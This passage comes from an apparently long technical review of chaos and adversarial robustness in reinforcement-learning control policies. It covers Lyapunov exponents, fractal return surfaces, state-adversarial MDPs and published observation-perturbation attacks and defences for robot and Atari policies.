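in an episode of 1,000. Starting with an error ten times smaller would delay this by only 14 steps. For Dreamer V3 on the pole swing-up, where the exponent was 0.0149, the same growth would take about 618 steps. The formula assumes steady growth, which fails once the difference is large, but direct simulation gives a similar picture. When Young and Pugeault changed the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees under a SAC policy, the trajectories diverged markedly after about 50 steps and the total rewards varied widely.

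### When the return stops being smooth

A growing difference between two trajectories matters to the return only if it outpaces the discount. Suppose one error displaces the state by $\delta$ and the gap then grows as $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. If the reward varies smoothly with the state, the reward at step $t$ changes by a similar amount, and discounting multiplies that change by $\gamma^t$. The total change in the return is then at most proportional to

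$$\delta \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} e^{(\lambda + \ln\gamma)\,t},$$

which is finite only if $\lambda < -\ln\gamma$. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, derive this condition. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is about 0.01, and Dreamer V3 exceeded it on all seven tasks, by a factor of 16 on Walker Walk.

Above the limit, the return can still change continuously with the starting state, but it may have no well-defined slope. An initial error of size $\delta$ grows to full size after about $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps. By then, discounting has shrunk the remaining rewards by a factor of $\delta^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha = -\ln\gamma/\lambda$, so the change in the return is at most proportional to $\delta^\alpha$. For $\lambda = 0.1614$, $\alpha$ is about 0.06, and halving this bound would require an initial error about 68,000 times smaller.

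Wang and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the bound is tight. The policy multiplies the state by a constant greater than 1 at every step, the state cannot leave the range from −1 to 1, and the cost at each step is the state's distance from zero. With a constant of 1.2 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a state that starts at exactly zero stays there, and its total cost is zero. A state that starts at $10^{-4}$ reaches the edge after 51 steps and has a total discounted cost of about 63. Starting at $10^{-8}$ still gives a total of about 38. The system isn't chaotic, because the state goes to the edge and stays there, so a positive exponent can also come from simple instability.

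Return surfaces that stay jagged at ever finer scales are called *fractal*. Young and Pugeault write that the surface is fractal whenever the exponent exceeds the limit, but the theorem only puts an upper bound on how rough the surface can be. A constant reward, for example, gives a flat surface however chaotic the motion. Wang and colleagues also point out that the return over a finite number of steps is smooth if the physics is, although its slope can be enormous after hundreds of steps of growth. The limit also depends on the discount, and it is zero for evaluations that add up rewards without discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

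Wang and colleagues tested the prediction by changing the parameters of randomly initialised networks in tiny steps. With a single pendulum, the return changed smoothly. With the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.43 with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the curve looked rougher at 0.99. For the Hopper, the curve was nearly straight at $\gamma = 0.8$ and jagged at 0.99. These networks were untrained, but Young and Pugeault found a similarly jagged return for a trained SAC policy on Walker Walk when they varied the size of one initial displacement.

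Training can succeed on such a surface because the policy acts partly at random while it learns. According to Wang, Herbert and Gao's *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), this randomness averages the return over nearby actions and smooths out the jagged detail. Too much randomness also erases narrow peaks where the best policies lie, which they offer as a reason these methods struggle with quadrotors.

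### Two ways to reduce the exponent

Young and Pugeault's first remedy adds a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. From the current state, the learned model predicts three possible futures over 15 steps, which differ because the model and the policy both involve chance. The penalty is the variance across these futures in both the predicted states and the model's internal memory. A policy that lets small differences grow produces futures that spread apart, so its penalty is higher. The method uses this variance in place of the Lyapunov exponent, which it never computes during training.

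| Task | Exponent, standard | Exponent, with penalty | Return, standard | Return, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |
| Pointmass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
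| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |

The maximum return is 1,000. Six of the seven exponents remained positive, and the one for Cartpole Swingup rose. On Walker Stand, an error of $10^{-4}$ would now take about 141 steps to reach a size of 1, up from 55. On Walker Walk it would take 66 instead of 57, which makes little practical difference.

Their second remedy works on policies that have already finished training. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, run the finished policy from 128 starting states and keep the observations from the most successful run as a reference. They then continue training with a new reward and drop the original one. At each step, the method finds the point on the reference run closest to the current observation and takes the next point as the target. The reward is

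$$\hat r = \frac{1}{\tfrac{17}{3}\,d^2 + 1},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the new observation and the target. It equals 1 on target and 0.15 at a distance of 1. The usual reward for making the simulated humanoid walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so the arms and legs can move in many different ways without losing reward. The new reward pulls every number in the observation toward the same trajectory.

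Young and Pugeault applied this to SAC and to PPO, an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience. The table shows the maximal exponents.

| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker Walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
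| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

The paper reports that exponents fell about tenfold for both algorithms, but its figures support this only for SAC, where they fell by factors of 8 to 56. For PPO, the largest reduction was about threefold, and the exponent on Walker Walk rose slightly. The PPO humanoids had barely learned their tasks, with returns of 84, 28 and 12 out of 1,000 before GIFT, so their low exponents don't indicate good control.

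With SAC on Humanoid Walk, the exponent fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034. An error that would have grown 10,000-fold in 48 steps would now grow only about 30-fold over a whole episode of 1,000 steps. The return rose slightly, from 920 to 940, so a humanoid can walk well with very little chaos. Every exponent is still positive, though, and convergence may be poor from starting states unlike those in the reference runs.

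*Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos* (Young, 2026), a doctoral thesis, covers both methods and describes the first as a tunable trade-off between performance and predictability. *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward* (Andrejev, 2026) uses the exponent itself as a reward. The task was to keep a pendulum upright by moving its pivot up and down. An earlier attempt with standard reinforcement learning had failed to find the rapid oscillation that makes this possible. With the new reward, the policy found the oscillation and also damped the pendulum's swing.

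### Does chaos make a policy fragile?

Young and Pugeault argue that chaotic policies are not robust, because one inaccurate observation can change everything that follows. However, their measurement displaces the true state once, by a tiny amount, and then gives the policy exact readings. A faulty sensor alters the reading rather than the state, and may do so at every step.

The exponent also does not measure how large an error the policy can withstand. A balanced pole with a negative exponent recovers from a tiny displacement but may fall after a larger one, and even a stable loop can amplify an error many times before it fades. In a chaotic loop, one tiny error is enough to completely change the later trajectory. More random errors of the same size may add little after that, but an attacker can use each new error to steer toward a fall. Young and Pugeault suggest that attackers could exploit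 the jagged return surface this way, but they did not test it.

A chaotic policy can still earn a high return. Dreamer V3's highest exponent was on Walker Stand, where it earned 973 out of 1,000. On Cartpole Balance, its trajectories never settled, but they stayed in a region where the reward is high. Young and Pugeault also measured an exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was negative on the three simple tasks, even for Dreamer V3, whose states diverged there. It was positive on the walker and cheetah tasks, so the differences in state did affect the rewards. Their plots of average performance show the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so the plots can hide occasional falls.

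Unpredictable trajectories can have predictable averages. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, illustrate this with the logistic map, in which two nearby starting values soon lead to unrelated sequences but the long-run share of time spent near each value is the same. They prove that the distribution of returns changes only gradually with the starting state if

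$$\gamma K_P < 1 ,$$

where $K_P$ limits how fast the distribution of next states shifts as the current state changes. They measure the shift by the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The condition is hard to meet. Young and Pugeault's simulations are deterministic, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues note that the condition fails for chaotic systems that are deterministic and fully observed. They expect the noise in practical systems to help, but simply adding zero-mean noise to the next state leaves $K_P$ unchanged, because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never smaller than the distance between their averages. Their experiments concern training and include no false readings. Learning the whole distribution of returns gave smoother training errors than learning only the average, but PPO,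 which does not model the distribution, converged in about a fifth of the time and earned the highest returns in three of the four tasks.

Whether a chaotic gait is dangerous depends on how close it comes to a fall. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, studied this by making small changes to the policy instead of the state. They took 600 policies from three algorithms, applied 1,000 alternative training updates to each, and ran each resulting policy for 1,000 steps. Policies with the same average return differed greatly in how often an update sharply reduced their return. For some, up to about 10% of updates cut it to less than half its most common value. In pairs of successful and failing runs, both usually earned the same reward until the failing one suddenly took a misstep. A changed parameter can alter the action at every step, so it is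 more like a persistent sensor fault than a single displacement of the state.

Fast separation can be a sign of good control. Two robots that approach an obstacle from almost the same position may pass it on opposite sides. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, treat high exponents at the edge of an obstacle as evidence that the policy avoids it. They use low exponents to limit how far trajectories can separate. If the exponents over 100 steps are at most 0.05 throughout a convex region, an initial displacement within that region can grow at most 148-fold in that time.

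Young and Pugeault (2024) tested the link between chaos and sensor errors most directly. They added random noise to every observation in six of the seven tasks, leaving out Pointmass, and compared Dreamer V3 with and without the penalty. The penalty improved performance under noise in four tasks, including Cartpole Swingup, where the exponent rose, but not Walker Stand, where it fell furthest. The benefit does not track the change in the exponent, although with three trained policies per task, some of the differences in the exponent may be chance. The penalty may help for another reason, such as favouring states whose future the model can predict well. GIFT lowered SAC's exponents far more, but its evaluation includes no noisy observations.

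## How is the problem stated as a decision problem with an adversary?

Young and Pugeault added random noise to a policy's observations, which shows how typical errors affect the policy. To find the most harm that errors of a given size can do, theorists turn the task into a decision problem with a second player, who chooses the errors.

### The state-adversarial MDP

The standard formulation is the SA-MDP of Zhang and colleagues, $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$. It adds $B$ to an ordinary MDP, where $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of each next state. For every state $s$, $B(s)$ is the set of readings that the adversary may show the policy. With an l-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, $B(s)$ contains all readings within $\epsilon$ of $s$ in that norm.

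Each step runs as follows:

1. The system is in the true state $s$.
2. The adversary, who knows $s$, picks a reading $\hat s = \nu(s)$ from $B(s)$.
3. The policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \hat s)$.
4. The reward and the next state follow from $a$ and the true state $s$.

In this basic version, the adversary $\nu$ is a fixed rule without memory, so it produces the same reading every time the system returns to a state. Many attacks fit this description because they compute each perturbation from the current state and a trained network.

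The SA-MDP resembles two older frameworks. In a *robust MDP*, the policy always observes the true state, but the transition probabilities are the most harmful ones in a given set. This suits uncertainty about the machine itself, such as its mass or the friction in its joints. In a *partially observable MDP*, the readings follow fixed probabilities that don't depend on the policy, whereas the adversary in an SA-MDP picks readings to hurt one particular policy.

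False readings change the state transitions under a policy as if the system's dynamics had been altered. If the adversary reports $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$. Unlike in a robust MDP, the policy determines which alterations are possible, so a policy that reacts less to its readings leaves the adversary fewer options.

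### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

Suppose the policy has finished training and no longer changes. Let $\tilde V(s)$ be its expected return from state $s$ when the adversary chooses every reading as harmfully as possible. This value satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

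For each permitted reading, the right-hand side adds the expected reward of the resulting action to the discounted value of the next state. The adversary picks the reading with the lowest total.

We can solve the equation by starting with any guess for $\tilde V$, putting it into the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Suppose two starting guesses differ by at most $c$ in any state. They enter only through the term $\gamma \tilde V(s')$, so for any given reading the two results differ by at most $\gamma c$. The minimum over readings then also differs by at most $\gamma c$. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most $\gamma$, so all starting guesses converge to the same solution. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 459 rounds to guarantee a hundredfold reduction in the difference.

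The term $\gamma \tilde V(s')$ also accounts for damage to the trajectory beyond the current decision. A reading that barely lowers the present reward may be the adversary's best choice if it steers the system toward a state from which the policy cannot recover. A step-by-step attack, which picks each reading for its effect on the current action, omits this term.

Zhang and colleagues show that the adversary's task is an ordinary MDP. The adversary's actions are the readings it can show the policy, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state, so a deterministic worst adversary exists. In larger tasks, attackers can approximate it with reinforcement learning. Finding the best policy is harder because the worst adversary changes whenever the policy does.

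### Three states and two actions

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a system that has three states and two actions, here called "stay" and "move".

| State | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | reward 0 | go to $S_2$, reward 1 |
| $S_2$ | reward 1 | go to $S_3$, reward 0 |
| $S_3$ | reward 1 | go to $S_1$, reward 0 |

With accurate readings, the best policy moves out of $S_1$ and stays in $S_2$ or $S_3$. It earns 1 at every step, so its return from any state is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

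The adversary can now show any state as any other. When the system is in $S_1$, the adversary shows $S_2$, so the policy stays and earns nothing. When the system is in $S_2$ or $S_3$, the adversary shows $S_1$, so the policy moves and earns nothing. A policy that tosses a coin at every step earns half a point per step on average, whatever state the adversary shows.

| Policy | Attacked return from $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
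|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 90% | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The first four rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last follows from the same equations. Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions, so the adversary can always trigger the wrong one and these policies earn nothing. The other two ignore their readings, so the adversary can't influence them, but each always takes the same action. A random policy can ignore its readings and still use both actions.

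For any random policy in an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy does at least as well from every state. But here, no deterministic policy does as well as the coin toss from all three states.

No policy is best from every state, either. To earn 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$, a policy must always stay, whatever it reads, because the adversary could show it anything there. But such a policy also stays in $S_1$ forever and earns nothing, whereas the coin toss earns 50. A designer therefore has to decide how much each starting state matters. Giving the starting states fixed probabilities makes "the best policy" well defined again.

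The example is extreme because the adversary can disguise any state as any other. A real sensor error of a few hundredths of a radian cannot make a fallen robot look upright. The same conflict arises on a smaller scale whenever two states require different actions and the permitted errors can make one look like the other.

### From changed actions to lost return

The coin toss loses nothing to the adversary because no reading changes its action probabilities. If readings change these probabilities only slightly, the loss should be limited too, and Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. It measures the change by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. Let $D$ be the largest such distance that a permitted false reading can cause in any state, and $R_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward for one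 step. If $V(s)$ is the return without an adversary, then

$$V(s) - \tilde V(s) \;\le\; 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D .$$

The quantity $D$ concerns single decisions, so an open-loop test can estimate it, while the left-hand side of the inequality concerns the whole trajectory. The inequality therefore gives a guarantee about the trajectory from the robustness of single decisions, but the guarantee is very weak.

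At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is $19{,}802\, R_{\max} D$. The return always lies between $-100 R_{\max}$ and $100 R_{\max}$, so the loss is at most $200 R_{\max}$. Once $D$ exceeds $200/19{,}802$, or about 1%, the bound is larger than any possible loss and so rules nothing out. For larger discount factors this threshold is lower, at roughly $1 - \gamma$.

Few policies are likely to stay below 1%. Policies that PPO trains for continuous control usually draw their actions from a normal distribution. If the action is a single number, shifting the mean by only 2.5% of the standard deviation produces a total variation distance of 1%. For a deterministic policy, $D$ jumps to 1 if any reading changes the action even slightly.

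A rough calculation explains the size of the constant. With a discount factor of 0.99, an episode effectively lasts about 100 steps. At each step a false reading changes the action with probability at most $D$, and a changed action costs at most $200 R_{\max}$, which happens if it ruins everything afterward. Multiplying these gives $20{,}000\, R_{\max} D$. (The published constant is slightly lower, apparently because the proof drops a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term.)

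The bound thus allows for a system that never recovers from a single wrong action. In a loop that recovers quickly, a changed action might reduce the total reward by no more than $2R_{\max}$. The same calculation then gives $200\, R_{\max} D$, or $20 R_{\max}$ when $D$ is 10%. The bound cannot reflect this difference because it does not include the system's dynamics. Researchers have mainly used it to justify training methods that penalise changes in the action distribution.

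### What memory adds

The policies so far act on the latest reading alone, but several readings together can reveal more than any one of them. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered cells and the adversary can shift its reading by at most one cell. A reading of 5 means that the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6. The robot then moves one cell to the right, to cell 5, 6 or 7. If the next reading is also 5, the robot can only be in cell 5 or 6, but a policy without memory would still have to consider cell 4.

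Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that when the adversary follows a fixed rule, each state produces each reading with a fixed probability, so the policy faces an ordinary partially observable MDP. The best policy for such a problem generally uses memory of past readings and actions.

Their demonstration uses a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1, in which the adversary can shift the observed position to a neighbouring cell. The ordinary optimal policy reaches the target when its readings are accurate, but the worst adversary repeatedly sends it into a trap. The policy was a lookup table, not a neural network, so approximation errors did not cause the failure. The researchers then computed a new policy for the same adversary, with a memory that could take eight values, and it earned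 almost the full reward. However, the adversary did not adapt to the new policy, and a new worst adversary might have done more damage.

The same researchers also compared neural networks with and without memory on four MuJoCo tasks, measuring each policy's lowest average return under six kinds of attack. With ordinary training, memory helped little. The Hopper's return rose from 636 to 784, but the Half-Cheetah's fell from −660 to −886. When the policies trained against an adversary that learned alongside them, memory helped on all four tasks. Walker2d's return rose from 2,213 to 3,219, and the return of Ant, a four-legged figure, rose from 33 to 716. Some of this gain may reflect weaker attacks, because the proof that a memoryless adversary can be the worst one applies only to memoryless policies. An attack may therefore fall further short of the worst case against a policy with memory.

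### When the adversary remembers too

Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, drop the fixed adversary and let both players use memory. They first show that a policy with memory cannot be best from every state, which the three-state example left open.

To earn any reward from $S_1$ when the adversary shows the true state, a policy with memory must have some probability of moving after some number of consecutive readings of $S_1$. If the agent starts in $S_3$ instead, the adversary can show it the same sequence of readings. The policy will then sometimes leave $S_3$ and lose reward, so it cannot earn the full 100 from there.

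This argument assumes that the policy doesn't observe its rewards. If it did, it could tell the two states apart after staying once, since staying earns 0 in $S_1$ and 1 in $S_3$. Deployed robots usually receive no reward signal, so the assumption is reasonable for them.

A best policy exists when the probabilities of the starting states are fixed, at least if the numbers of states and actions are finite. It forms a *Nash equilibrium* with some adversary, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Kaplowitz and colleagues compute approximate equilibria by splitting each step in two, so that the adversary first chooses a reading and the policy then chooses an action. This turns the SA-MDP into a type of game for which an algorithm already existed. The algorithm keeps lower and upper bounds on the policy's return and narrows the gap between them until it is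 small enough.

Memory can help either the policy or the adversary. In a small game with two decisions, the policy's expected return was 0.25 when neither had memory and 0 when both did, because the adversary could remember the policy's first action and choose its false readings accordingly.

In the Atari game Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, memory helped the policy. From the standard starting position, the best policy was a fixed sequence of moves that ignored the screen, so false readings could not hurt it. The researchers therefore used two equally likely starting positions, similar enough for the adversary to disguise one as the other. The expected return was 0.857 without an adversary, about 0.759 when neither the policy nor the adversary had memory, and 0.817 when both had it. Giving both memory recovered about 60% of the return lost to the adversary.

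The Freeway game covered only twelve decisions, or about six seconds of play. Randomly generated games took an average of 1.5 seconds to solve with six steps and 52 seconds with eight. A simulated walker's episode has 1,000 steps, so solving such tasks exactly is far from feasible.

Another approach treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), the policy commits first, and the attacker, who observes the true state, responds. An exact solution would be a policy that does best from every starting state against an attacker who adapts to it. The three-state example has no such policy, and the method is designed to find an approximate solution instead.

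### When no false reading changes the best action

All these difficulties arise because a false reading can make one state look like another that calls for a different action. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, assume that this never happens. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally with accurate readings. Their *consistency assumption* requires that

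$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s, a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s, a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } \hat s \in B(s),$$

where $\arg\max$ stands for the action or actions with the highest value.

If the assumption holds, the ordinary optimal policy is also an optimal robust policy. When it receives a false reading, it takes an action that is also best in the true state, so no adversary can reduce its reward and no other policy can achieve a higher one. Designers therefore do not have to trade performance for robustness.

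Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later built the assumption into the problem in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. They remove from $B(s)$ every reading that would change the best action, and call the result the *intrinsic* SA-MDP. They argue that this makes a negligible difference in complex tasks, because the best action can change only near states where two actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ jumps, and such states are rare. For a state described by $d$ numbers, they put the share of affected states at around $\epsilon^d$, which is tiny when $d$ is large.

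That estimate is much too optimistic for most control tasks. The 2024 paper proves it only when $Q^*$ is continuous and the number of tied states is finite. If one action is best in one region and another is best elsewhere, every continuous path between the two regions must cross a tied state. In two or more dimensions, finitely many tied states cannot block every path, so on a connected state space the proof covers only nearly trivial tasks in which the same action is best almost everywhere.

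The states where two actions tie for best normally form a surface that divides the state space. For example, a state in Walker2d has 17 numbers. If each lies between −1 and 1, and the best action switches when the first number changes sign, then a false reading with $\epsilon = 0.05$ can change the best action in 5% of all states. If the tie occurred only at a single point, the fraction of states within $\epsilon$ of it in every number would be about $8 \times 10^{-23}$.

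Even 5% may understate the problem, because trajectories do not visit all states equally often. For example, a policy may have to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart either left or right. The best action switches close to the upright position, where a good policy keeps the pole nearly all the time.

The theory also assumes a finite set of actions. When the action is continuous, such as a torque, the best action usually changes a little with every change in the state, so the condition fails almost everywhere. These small changes may do little harm, but the theorem no longer guarantees that.

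The assumption is most plausible for images. If an attacker changes every pixel of a Pong screen by one level of brightness, the ball is still in the same place and the best move is the same. Li and colleagues give Atari examples in which an attack changed the network's action but not the best action. They also trained policies that earned nearly the same reward with and without an attack on four Atari games. But that comparison used a step-by-step attack, so it does not show that the policies would withstand a planned one.

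Trained policies are fragile even when the ordinary optimal policy is robust. The 2024 paper attributes this to training, which reduces the *average* error in the network's estimate of $Q^*$, whereas robustness requires the *largest* error to be small. The paper constructs a task in which the estimate can be arbitrarily accurate on average, yet every state still has a harmful false reading within the attacker's reach. The errors occupy thin regions scattered throughout the state space, so a policy with accurate readings rarely enters one, but an attacker can always find one nearby.

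Training against the worst adversary should then produce a policy that performs well both with and without attacks. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested this on four MuJoCo tasks in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. The table gives average returns without attack and under the most damaging of six attacks.

| Task | No attack, ordinary training | No attack, adversarial training | Worst attack, ordinary training | Worst attack, adversarial training |
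|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training made the policies much more robust but reduced their return when not under attack by 32% to 72%. The authors attribute this loss to the training process. Policy gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop where no small step helps, and the worst-case adversary creates more such points. In a simple example from the same paper, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a low return.

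Another possible explanation is that the consistency assumption fails in these tasks, which have continuous actions, so that robustness does reduce performance. Results from the paper's own method, which weakens the adversary during training and mixes in ordinary training, partly support the first explanation. On all four tasks, the resulting policies had higher returns than the adversarially trained ones, both without attack and under the worst attack, so the low returns in the table were not an unavoidable result of robustness. But the new policies still lost between 34% and 64% of their return under the worst attack. An optimal policy would lose nothing if the assumption held, so either training still falls well short of the optimum or the assumption is wrong for these tasks.

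## How much more damage does an attack do when it plans ahead?

Each worst-case return in the previous section's comparison of training methods was the lowest under six attacks. Some of these attacks choose false readings by considering only the current action, while others learn a strategy for the whole episode. With the same policy and the same budget, a simulated walker can lose 3% of its return under one attack and 93% under another.

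### Attacks on one action at a time

The first attacks on reinforcement learning policies used methods from image classification. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to policies for four Atari games in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They assumed that the policy's preferred action $a^*$ was the right one and changed the screen image to make it less likely by raising the loss $-\log \pi(a^* \mid \hat s)$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changes of at most 0.001 per pixel often cut the score by half or more. Perturbations computed on one policy also harmed others trained for the same game, though less so if those were trained with a different algorithm.

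This attack perturbs every frame and treats all frames alike. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared attack schedules on Pong. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, did little damage. Perturbing only when the policy's own value estimate was high, about 120 times per episode, did far more, because the value estimate is high when the agent is about to score. In another test, they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame, so an error doesn't have to adapt at each step to do harm.

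In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked only when there was a large gap between the policy's probabilities for its most and least preferred actions. A large gap suggests that the choice of action matters. On five Atari games, this attack reduced the reward as much as perturbing every step did, while perturbing only a quarter as many steps.

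The same paper claims the first planning-based attack on such an agent. The attacker picks a target state and trains a model to predict future video frames. At each step, the attacker samples 2,000 sequences of actions, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the target, and samples again around those. The attacker then perturbs the screen so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the resulting state. This led the victim to the target more than 70% of the time. But the plan assumes that the attacker can make the victim take any action, which a small perturbation budget may not allow, and the attacker has to know in advance which state would be harmful.

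### Choosing the wrong action

Making the best action less likely does not determine which action replaces it. It could be the second best. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, aimed for the worst one. They used the critic $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a policy with continuous actions, the attack looks for the reading

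$$\hat s = \arg\min_{\hat s \in B(s)} Q\big(s, \pi(\hat s)\big).$$

In the 2020 paper that introduced the SA-MDP, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the original gradient used the false reading as input to both the policy and the critic. They corrected it by giving the critic the true state, and found this version more successful.

This attack can fail badly, even though the critic estimates the return over the whole future and so should account for later damage. In the 2020 tests, the attack lowered Walker2d's return only from 4,620 to 4,589, and Humanoid's return rose from 5,271 to 5,495. The critic may be inaccurate, or so sensitive to small changes that its gradient gives no useful direction. The attacker also may not have the critic, since a deployed policy runs without it.

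The third reason applies to PPO, the algorithm used to train the policies in these tests. PPO's critic estimates only the value $V(s)$ of a state, not the value of each action, so the attack has to look for a reading $\hat s$ with a low $V(\hat s)$. But a reading that looks bad may not make the policy act badly. A walker whose sensors falsely show that it is about to trip may still take a good step.

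Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that do not need the original critic. The *maximal action difference* attack (MAD) looks for the reading that changes the action most:

$$\hat s = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\pi(\hat s) - \pi(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\pi(\hat s) - \pi(s)\big),$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the policy's average action and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the random noise that it adds. The idea comes from their bound on the lost return, but that bound only limits the loss from above, so a large change in the action may cost nothing.

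*Robust Sarsa* trains a new critic for the finished policy. The attacker runs the policy and fits $Q$ so that

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}).$$

A penalty limits how sharply $Q$ changes when the action changes slightly, so that its gradient is a more reliable guide. The attack then minimises $Q(s, \pi(\hat s))$ as before. It estimates how much one wrong action reduces long-run reward, but assumes that all later readings will be accurate.

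These attacks are still in common use. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own attack with random noise, MAD and two critic-based attacks, and none of these four baselines learns a strategy for the episode.

### Learning a strategy for the whole episode

As the previous section explained, an adversary facing a fixed policy has an ordinary MDP to solve. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that an attacker can do this in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. This is still difficult when the MDP is large. Walker2d would have $10^{17}$ states even if each of its 17 state variables could take only ten values.

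In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network as the adversary, an approach later called SA-RL. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The adversary observes the true state and outputs a perturbation.
2. The algorithm clips the perturbation to the budget and adds it to the reading.
3. The victim acts on the false reading, and the simulator produces a reward $r_t$ and the next state.
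4. The adversary receives $-r_t$, and PPO adjusts its network to earn more.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's gradients or weights, but must be able to run the victim many times and observe its rewards. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the Robust Sarsa attack made the robot stop, with a small positive return. The learned adversary made it move backward, which gave returns of −872 on Ant and −660 on HalfCheetah.

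SA-RL has to learn a perturbation for every number in the reading. An Atari policy typically reads four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, but chooses among at most 18 actions. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) made the learning problem smaller by splitting their attack, PA-AD, into a *director* and an *actor*. The director is a network that observes the true state and chooses how the victim's behaviour should change, for example toward a particular action. The actor is a gradient calculation that finds a reading within the budget to produce that change. Only the director has to learn, and as in SA-RL, its reward is the negative of the victim's.

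Sun and colleagues prove that the split does not weaken the attack when the victim picks among finitely many actions at random, because the best possible director still produces a worst-case adversary. If changing the victim's action probabilities in one state lowers the return, changing them further in the same direction never raises it again. The actor can therefore always push as far as the budget allows, and the director only has to find the best direction. For continuous actions, they use a variant in which the director chooses a target action and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as possible.

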